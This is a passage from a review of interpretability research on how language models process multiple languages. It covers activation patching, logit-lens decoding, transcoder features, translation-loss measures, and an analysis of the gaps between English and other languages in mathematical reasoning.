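When the good run translated into a language other than English, the output usually switched to that language later, at layers 22 to 24, and did so less often. The highest rate was 44%, for a Chinese donor and outputs that should have been in Khmer. The patch rarely worked between closely related languages. A Swedish donor changed 12% of outputs in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and a Russian donor changed 8% of Ukrainian outputs.

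Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model settles on a specific non-English language only at about layer 24. For the related languages, this figure depends on the few outputs that changed, because Qian and Scherrer define the starting layer as the median among those cases. Logit lens results give some independent support. When the unaltered model translated from English into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed between 5% and 10% up to layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. Chinese characters also appeared from layer 24.

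But the lens shows when words in a language become likely, and the model may have represented the request for that language earlier. The receiving prompt may also counteract the change, because it still contains the name of the original target language and five examples in it, which later layers can read again. A Swedish signal could be present at layer 16 but too weak to override this evidence for Nynorsk.

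The three events occurred in the same order in two other models. The table shows the layer at which each event began and the matched donor's advantage over the shuffled donor, in chrF++ points.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific non-English language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
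| Matched donor's advantage at the switch to English | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched donor's advantage one layer later | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

The advantage at the switch is practically zero only in Gemma. It is larger in Qwen than in Llama, although it is statistically significant in Llama and not in Qwen. The switch in Llama also builds up gradually from layer 10 to layer 13. A single layer therefore separates language from content much more cleanly in Gemma than in the other two models, although content has its main effect after the switch in all three.

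### Is the early switch really a default?

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as a default English signal, produced before the model settles on the requested language. The pooled experiment can't establish this, because the good run in all six pairs was supposed to translate into English, so every donor state came from a prompt that ended in "English:". The shuffled donor removes the sentence but keeps the request for English, and so do the other two controls. The result shows that the state at layer 16 carries an instruction to write English, which any account would predict after a prompt that asks for English.

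If the model defaults to English, English should appear even when no one has asked for it. To test this, researchers could copy the layer-16 state from a translation into Russian into a run that should produce Khmer. Some outputs should switch to English if the layer holds an English default, or to Russian if it holds the requested language. Qian and Scherrer ran patches of this kind, but they grouped all outputs outside the two target languages, including English, as "other".

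The later onset for non-English donors is better evidence that English is special. If layer 16 carried every request equally well, Russian and Chinese should take over as early as English. However, Qian and Scherrer describe the early group as high-resource languages in the Latin alphabet, and German, the donor's target in one pair, also fits. A German donor that makes the model write German at these layers transfers a request that isn't specific to English.

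An earlier experiment by Dumas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ran Llama-2-7B on two prompts, one translating "book" from German into Italian and the other translating "lemon" from French into Chinese, and copied the last-token state from the first into the second.

| Layer of the copied state | Output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

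Here too, the language changes before the content and at a similar depth, but this time the language is Italian. The model evidently represented a specific non-English target by layer 12, long before the late stage that Qian and Scherrer describe. But single words are an easier task than whole sentences, and Italian may, like German, be one of the languages that transfer early.

The logit lens gives the most direct sign of an English default in Gemma. As the unaltered model translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words such as articles rose to 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33. This looks like a temporary preference for English, since nobody had asked for English output, but the English source sentence could also explain it. The timing doesn't fit the proposed order either. At layer 16, where the English default should already be in place, these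 words had a probability of only 1.2%, and their probability peaked five layers after the content had appeared.

Gemma may well have an English default like the one Lindsey and colleagues describe in Haiku, since both models seem to need less to produce English than other languages. The patching results are compatible with such a default, but they don't independently confirm the logit lens results.

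### Features that describe a language without controlling it

Qian and Scherrer also asked whether a few sparse autoencoder features account for the switch to English. The top 50 features reproduced 80% of the difference between the average good and bad states at layer 13 and 76% at layer 17, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the difference has its effect. Using 100 features at layer 15 raised the share only to 54%.

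Changing the features had no effect either. When the researchers removed features associated with the bad run's language, added features associated with English, or did both, the share of English outputs stayed between 0% and 5%. Copying whole states or adding the average difference raised it to between 76% and 97%. So although the signal is easy to express as one direction, it is hard to build from a few interpretable features.

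Related languages showed the reverse. At layers 24 and 25, the top 50 features reproduced 91% to 95% of the difference between Swedish and Nynorsk or between Russian and Ukrainian, but changing the features didn't switch the language. Replacing the whole state hardly worked either, so this failure is weak evidence about the features. Other positions in the prompt probably keep the model writing Nynorsk.

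The comparison is convincing only for Gemma, where the autoencoders reproduce the states with 90% to 96% accuracy. In Qwen the figure is 45% to 73%, so the missing signal could be in the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In Llama it is 26% to 55%, and the researchers did not run the test. Even in Gemma, another autoencoder might find features for the switch that this one lacks. Still, a search for language-specific features can evidently miss the signal that determines which language the model writes.

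### A shared space without English

Haiku and Gemma were both trained on plenty of English, so studying them can't show whether a shared middle stage depends on it. To find out, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. The models in their main series have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. They were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 90% down to an even 20%. Another model of the same design was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

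They trained transcoders on these models and scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across languages. LAPE uses the same idea, but here the high scores matter because they mark shared features. In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again toward the output. The model without English had the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. A small series of four-layer models did not show this pattern, so the pattern may require a certain depth.

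The experiment by Harrasse and colleagues shows that a shared space can form without English or any other dominant language. They call the space an architectural property, which is a strong claim to base on one small design. The entropy score alone doesn't show that the shared features represent meaning, since a feature for commas or the start of a sentence would also score high. Their graphs for individual sentences give some evidence that they do, because they contain clusters of middle-layer features for related words in several languages. The features that select articles and similar words remained mostly specific to one language, as Schut and colleagues had found.

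In the late layers, a few features are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Harrasse and colleagues set the original language's features to zero and added those of another language. This moved the right word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but usually not to first place without further adjustments. The late features therefore influence the output language but don't fully control it.

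Languages that dominate training have fewer of these high-frequency features. The researchers interpret this as another sign that English is the default and needs less explicit support. Another possible explanation, which also applies to the low LAPE count for English in Llama-2, is that features that develop for English also serve other languages.

### Translating without a route for each pair

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, propose that models translate by reading a sentence into a shared feature space and writing the translation from there. "Interlingua" is an old term in machine translation for a representation that belongs to no particular language. If the hypothesis is right, the quality of a translation should depend on how well the model handles each language separately, with little contribution from the particular combination. They tested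 this on Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B with the equation

$$t_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\,l_S + \beta_T\,l_T$$

where $t_{ST}$ is the BLEU score for translating from language $S$ into language $T$, and $l_S$ and $l_T$ are the model's scores on a test in each language. With scores from a multiple-choice knowledge test, the equation explained 74% of the variation between language pairs in Llama and 51% in Aya. Adding a term for the product $l_S \cdot l_T$ improved neither figure by more than 0.2 points.

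The product term is a weak test for pair-specific mechanisms because it can't represent how closely two languages are related. If Portuguese and Turkish had the same test score, the equation would predict equally good translations from Spanish into both. A second analysis, which gives each source language and each target language its own constant, is more informative. It explains 93% of the variation in Llama and 88% in Aya, so pair-specific effects can account for at most 7% and 12%.

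This counts against a separate mechanism for each language pair, but not against English as the intermediate language. Translating through English takes two steps, each involving only one other language, so the equation would fit just as well. Part of the fit may also come from how BLEU measures quality. Scores varied much more between target languages than between source languages, and Brinton and colleagues note that this could be an effect of counting matching words.

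Their second line of evidence concerns attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. For 56 translation directions among eight languages, they estimated how much each head makes the model prefer the correct translation after the model reads the right source sentence instead of another one. Many of the most influential heads were the same across directions, and some ranked among the top 20 in all 56. In Llama-3.1-8B, the important heads are in layers 13 and 14, about where Qian and Scherrer found that content reaches the last token in the same model.

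Disabling the ten most helpful heads for a target language lowered BLEU about twice as much as disabling random heads from the same layers. It also weakened the model's preference for correct answers on the knowledge test, which involves no translation. The effect on a grammar test was smaller. These heads may do a general job, such as bringing information from earlier text to the point where the model writes its answer. That would fit the hypothesis, but it wouldn't show what form the information takes.

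The third test has the most practical value. Brinton and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 100 million tokens of either Xhosa-English sentence pairs or unrelated texts that were 80% Xhosa. The sentence pairs raised BLEU for Xhosa-to-English translation from 16.8 to 24.9, and the unrelated texts raised it to 24.8. In the smaller TinyAya-3B, the unrelated texts produced 73% of the gain from sentence pairs. A model that already writes good English thus seems to need practice in reading Xhosa more than examples of translation. Because the target was English, this result too doesn't show whether the shared space is neutral or close to English.

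### How well does this order fit MWork?

These studies agree with MWork that the middle layers share much of their processing between languages and that conversion into a particular language happens late. Gandikota and colleagues find this even when the content comes from an image. In Qwen3-VL, some attention heads retrieve a concept from the image that doesn't depend on the language of the question, and other heads and feed-forward blocks in the late layers turn it into a word. The transfer neurons that move states toward the output language also cluster near the end of the network.

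The boundaries between stages fit less well. Zhao and colleagues assigned generation to the last two or three of 32 layers, but in Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, a specific target language begins to take effect around layer 24. A longer generation stage would help explain why switching off neurons in only the last few layers barely affected summaries.

Models seem to represent the language and content of their answers in parallel and combine them late, whereas MWork leaves the language to the final stage. In Haiku, features for the language are active from the first few layers, and in Llama-2 the choice of Italian is in place before the concept to be translated. The shared middle stage doesn't depend on English, since a model trained without any English also developed one.

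The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues point out that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when multilingual models recall facts, with the content entering the residual stream before the language. The language may come later in factual recall because the model has to infer it from the text of the question, whereas a translation prompt names the target language and shows several examples of it.

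## Where do answers in weaker languages go wrong?

Suppose someone asks a model in Marathi what the capital of the United Kingdom is and gets a wrong answer. The model may have misread the question, failed to recall London, or recalled London and then failed to write the name in Marathi. Each error needs a different remedy. Training the model to read Marathi better won't help if it already recalls the right city.

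Researchers can tell these errors apart in two main ways. They can decode the middle layers and check whether the right answer appeared there before the model wrote a wrong one. They can also do one step for the model, such as giving it a correct English translation of the question, and count how many errors disappear.

### Words that disappear in the last layers

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that much of the poor output in weaker languages occurs because models find the right concept but can't express it in the target language. To test this, they had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 common words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, and decoded the models' middle layers. Both models officially support Spanish and Hindi, but not Telugu.

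They used the logit lens to read a word at each of the last ten layers, then looked each one up in a dictionary they had compiled with Google Translate. They counted a model as having found the concept if any layer before the last gave a correct translation in any language except the source language. The final answer had to be correct in the target language.

One prompt was for the Uzbek translation of the Spanish word "lento" ("slow"). The right answer is "sekin", but the third-to-last layer gave "chậm", Vietnamese for "slow". In a translation from Hindi to Turkish, a late layer gave the Korean word for "animal" with a Turkish plural ending. Both models' middle layers often held the right concept in a language other than the source or target. If the final answer is then wrong, the measure counts the error as a failure to convert the concept into the target language.

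For each source word $x$, let $m(x)$ be 1 if the concept appeared before the last layer and 0 if it didn't, and let $c(x)$ be 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The translation loss proportion is

$$\mathrm{TLP} = \frac{\sum_x \left(m(x) - c(x)\right)}{\sum_x \left(1 - c(x)\right)}$$

Suppose the concept appears for 320 of the 400 words but only 40 final answers are correct. In 280 of the 360 failures, the concept appeared but the final answer was still wrong, so the TLP is 78%. In the other 22%, the concept never appeared. The table gives averages over all target languages.

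| Source language | Concept found, Aya-23 | TLP, Aya-23 | TLP, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Translation loss caused more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1. Leaving out pairs with Telugu as the source or English as the target raises these figures to 100% and 90%. The share of failures caused by translation loss was highest for weaker target languages, reaching 82.3% for Spanish to Catalan in Aya-23 and 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama-3.1. Translations into German, Italian and Portuguese usually succeeded, and more of the remaining failures came from concepts the model had never found.

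A low TLP doesn't mean that a model converts concepts well. When Aya-23 translated from Telugu to Cebuano, it failed to find the concept for 74% of words and then converted almost none of the others correctly, yet the TLP was only about 26%.

Scale seems to help models convert a concept into the target language more than it helps them find the concept. In a check of four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 found the concept about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version but gave more correct final answers. Its TLP was lower but still high.

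The results also suggest that models don't always hold the answer as an English word. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct middle-layer words in Llama-3.1 and 30.7% in Aya-23. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages. The instructions were always in English, which may have raised English's share.

### Is the translation loss overstated?

If the middle layers hold a concept in a form that doesn't decode as a word, the lens can miss it, which would make the TLP too low. Two features of the scoring probably make the TLP too high.

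First, a middle-layer word can match many more accepted translations than the final answer can. The dictionary sizes that Bafna and colleagues list imply that a middle-layer word for a Spanish prompt can match any of about 200 translations in 35 languages. The final answer has an average of 9.8 accepted translations in German, but only 2.3 in Marathi and 1.4 in Catalan. A correct Catalan synonym that is missing from the dictionary would count as a translation failure.

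Second, "lento" also means "slow" in Italian and Portuguese, so the measure would count a model as having found the concept even if it had only copied the Spanish word into its middle layers. Körner and colleagues found that a model often copies the source word when it doesn't know the translation, so this could happen regularly. Excluding middle-layer words that match the source word would show how often it does. Without that check, the highest figures for Catalan and Marathi are best read as upper estimates.

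Translating a single word also requires little besides understanding it. A harder task gives a model more chances to fail before the conversion begins.

### Facts that the model recalls and then loses

Factual questions are a harder test because the model has to recall something that isn't in the prompt. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) collected 2,619 facts in 17 languages and tested Llama-2-7B and a small version of BLOOM on them. When they asked Llama-2 for the capital of Canada in Chinese, the lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered "多伦多" (Toronto).

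To see whether this was typical, they tracked the rank of the correct answer among all tokens, averaged over the questions the models got wrong. The correct answer rose toward the top in the middle layers, as it did when the models were right. In the final layers, a wrong answer in the target language ranked above it. But an average rank can't show how many errors follow this pattern.

Their attempted repair gives a rough idea. For each language, they fitted a linear function that predicts the final state from an earlier one,

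$$h_{\text{final}} \approx W h_n + b$$

using questions that the model had answered correctly. They then used the function to skip the remaining layers. In Llama-2, where the function started from layer 30 of 32, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%. In BLOOM it rose from 43.2% to 51.7%. The late state must therefore have contained enough information for some correct answers that the last layers would have spoiled. The gains amount to a net repair of about 16% of Llama-2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. Some late failures may have remained, because the switch to the target language begins at about layer 28 in Llama-2, before the shortcut starts.

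In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B incomplete factual statements in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it completed only 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer was the lens's top prediction around layer 21, but the correct answer in the target language never reached the top. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never reached the top either.

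The late failures don't seem to come from a lack of vocabulary. When Lu and colleagues gave the model the English answer and asked for a translation, it was right 56.1% of the time. They therefore subtracted the model's average state on factual prompts from its average state on translation prompts, and added the difference at layer 21 while the model answered factual questions. This raised the share of correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7% among cases where the correct English answer had appeared.

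This shows that the model could often make the conversion but didn't. The added vector may have made the model less likely to answer in English rather than better at translating, since translation prompts name the output language and the factual prompts didn't. Counting the correct answers given in English before and after the intervention would distinguish these explanations.

The more common failure, in which the English answer never appears, may have several causes. In English prompts, the word for the relation, such as "religion" in a prompt about Thailand's main religion, often appears in the lens before the answer does. At layer 16, it was the top prediction for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Five solved examples in the same language raised this figure and made correct answers more common. Lu and colleagues got part of this benefit by taking the average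 state from prompts with examples and adding it at layer 3. Combined with the translation vector, this raised accuracy by 19 points on average. The model had evidently stored many of the facts but often failed to identify the relation in the prompt without this help.

Late failures also occur in factual recall, but they account for a smaller share of errors than in word translation. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Bafna and colleagues accepted a correct word in any language at any of several layers, while Lu and colleagues required the English answer to rank first. Factual recall is also harder, because a model that has interpreted a question about Thailand still has to retrieve the answer, whereas after interpreting "lento" it has little left to do except convert the meaning into the target language.

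### When the translation is in the text

Models that write out their reasoning often begin by translating the question into English, and researchers can read that translation without a lens. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that two of the larger models they tested, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoned in one language and answered in another more than 90% of the time, usually reasoning in English and answering in the language of the question. The language of the written reasoning is not evidence about the language of the middle layers, or vice versa.

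Tam and colleagues made four models reason in a chosen language by writing the start of the reasoning for them, such as "Okay" for English. On mathematics problems in Swahili, average accuracy was 57.4% with English reasoning and 25.9% with Swahili reasoning. The corresponding figures were 70.0% and 46.2% for Telugu, and 87.7% and 85.9% for Chinese. Part of the drop may come from forcing models to reason in languages they were rarely trained to reason in. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* trained versions of Qwen3 to reason in other languages. These came much closer to the English version, and the remaining gap was mostly on complex reasoning tests.

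Reasoning in English doesn't make the languages equal, however. Even then, the models scored 30 points lower on Swahili questions than on Chinese ones.

### Which step causes the gap in mathematics?

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divided this gap into understanding, reasoning and generation. Understanding means getting the meaning of the question into the English reasoning, and generation means putting the result into the final response. All three are steps in the written text, not groups of layers, and each step uses the whole network many times.

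The researchers started the reasoning with the benchmark's own English version of the question to remove errors of understanding. To remove errors of generation, they took the answer from the reasoning rather than the final response. They attributed any remaining gap to reasoning.

The two interventions can overlap, so Kang and colleagues averaged the effect of each with and without the other. If $S_0$ is the original accuracy, $S_U$ the accuracy with the English question, $S_T$ the accuracy with the answer taken from the reasoning and $S_{UT}$ the accuracy with both, the contribution of understanding is

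$$\phi_U = \frac{1}{2}\left[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\right]$$

On the easiest set of problems, Qwen3-4B solved 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. Giving the model the English question raised the Swahili score to 88.0%, taking the answer from its reasoning raised it to 31.7%, and doing both raised it to 90.1%. The English question therefore added 58.7 points on its own and 58.4 points when the answer was taken from the reasoning. The average of these gains, about 58.6 points, is the contribution of understanding, and it makes up 87% of the gap. The table gives the same calculation for five languages.

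| Language | Accuracy | Accuracy with the English question | Understanding | Reasoning | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.3% | 88.0% | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 87.7% | 68% | 27% | 5% |
| Bengali | 83.2% | 94.4% | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Thai | 85.1% | 92.0% | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| German | 88.0% | 89.6% | 22% | 78% | 0% |

Averaged over the nine languages other than English, weighted by the size of their gaps, understanding accounts for about 71% of the gap, reasoning for 26% and generation for 2%. Swahili alone makes up 44% of the total gap, so it strongly affects these averages. But understanding also accounts for most of the Swahili gap, about 86%, on the hardest problems, which come from mathematics competitions.

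The reasoning share is less reliable because it includes everything the two interventions missed. In German, it is 78% of a gap of only 8.5 points, and some of it could come from problems with the German version of the test.

The understanding share could also be too high. The model may have seen the English originals in training, so their wording could help it recall a solution as well as understand the question. When new translations by GPT-4.1 replaced the original English, accuracy still reached 85.3% for Swahili, which suggests that recall isn't the main explanation there. For Telugu, accuracy was only 80.5%, compared with 87.7% using the original English, so the wording or quality of the translation matters more.

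Larger models understand Swahili better but still benefit from an English translation. Without one, accuracy on the easiest Swahili problems rose from 7.2% in Qwen3-1.7B to 73.3% in Qwen3-14B. Giving Qwen3-14B the English question raised its accuracy by another 18.7 points.

### Why do the two methods blame different steps?

Bafna and colleagues attribute errors mostly to the conversion into the target language, while Kang and colleagues find that generation hardly matters. The tasks explain much of this difference. Kang and colleagues used mathematics problems, whose answers are numbers that are easy to write in any language, so very few generation failures could show up. In Bafna and colleagues' word-translation task, the model was usually strong in the source language and often weak in the language it had to write.

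When the source word was in Telugu, Aya-23 mostly failed to find the concept. This exception in the word-translation results agrees with the mathematics results. By both methods, then, most errors occur when the model has to read or write the weaker language. If a test required a full explanation in Swahili of an English problem, a much larger share of the errors would probably come from generation.

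### Errors that English reasoning adds

If a model mistranslates a question into English, reasoning in the original language could avoid the error. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language on school mathematics and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Reasoning in English generally gave more correct answers, especially for questions in weaker languages and on GPQA Diamond.

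They also found cases where reasoning in English did worse. In one problem, Mike writes two five-page letters to each of three pen pals every week. Each page takes six minutes, so he spends three hours writing. QwQ-32B answered correctly when it reasoned in Hindi. When it reasoned in English, it took the question to mean two letters in total and answered two hours.

Saji and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the wrong answers for mistranslations and omissions. In mathematics, it found such errors in 77% of the wrong answers for low-resource languages and 30% for high-resource ones. On the science questions, the figures were 44% and 33%.

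These percentages don't show that the mistranslation caused the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini judged only whether the reasoning had omitted or mistranslated information, not whether the model being tested would have solved the problem without the error. Its judgements also agreed only moderately with those of native speakers (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The Hindi sentence in the pen-pal example is itself ambiguous. It literally reads "They send 2 letters each week", whereas the English original specifies that each person sends two. The Hindi reasoning happened to follow the intended reading. Unclear translations in a benchmark would also inflate the understanding share in the study by Kang and colleagues, because the English original supplies information missing from the translation.

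### Translating only when the model needs it

If misunderstanding causes most of the gap, a system could translate only the questions that the model misunderstands. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect misunderstandings from Qwen3-4B's internal state at the end of its reasoning. Translating only the questions that the classifier flagged, about 19% of the total, raised average accuracy on the easiest problems from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating every question raised it to 89.4%.

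The classifier probably reacts partly to the difficulty of the mathematics, not only to misunderstanding. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that with Qwen3-8B, it flagged for translation 63.5% of the hardest problems that were already in English.

Kang and Kim instead trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to decide for themselves when to request an English translation. For each training question, they sampled four answers with the translation and four without. They counted the translation as useful if it raised the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. Requesting a translation slightly increased the reward for a correct answer when the translation was useful and slightly reduced it otherwise.

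The training questions were in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, but the models also learned to request translations for Yoruba and Zulu, and rarely did so for high-resource languages. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 8.4 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same task. Much of this gain came from GPT-4.1, which supplied the translations during the test. The result therefore shows that the model learned when to request a translation, but it doesn't show that the model learned to understand Yoruba.

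When the untrained models misunderstood a question, they often expressed doubt about its meaning in their reasoning but then gave a confident final answer. A user who can't read English would miss this sign that the model needed help. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) argues more broadly that English reasoning limits who can inspect how a model reached its answer.
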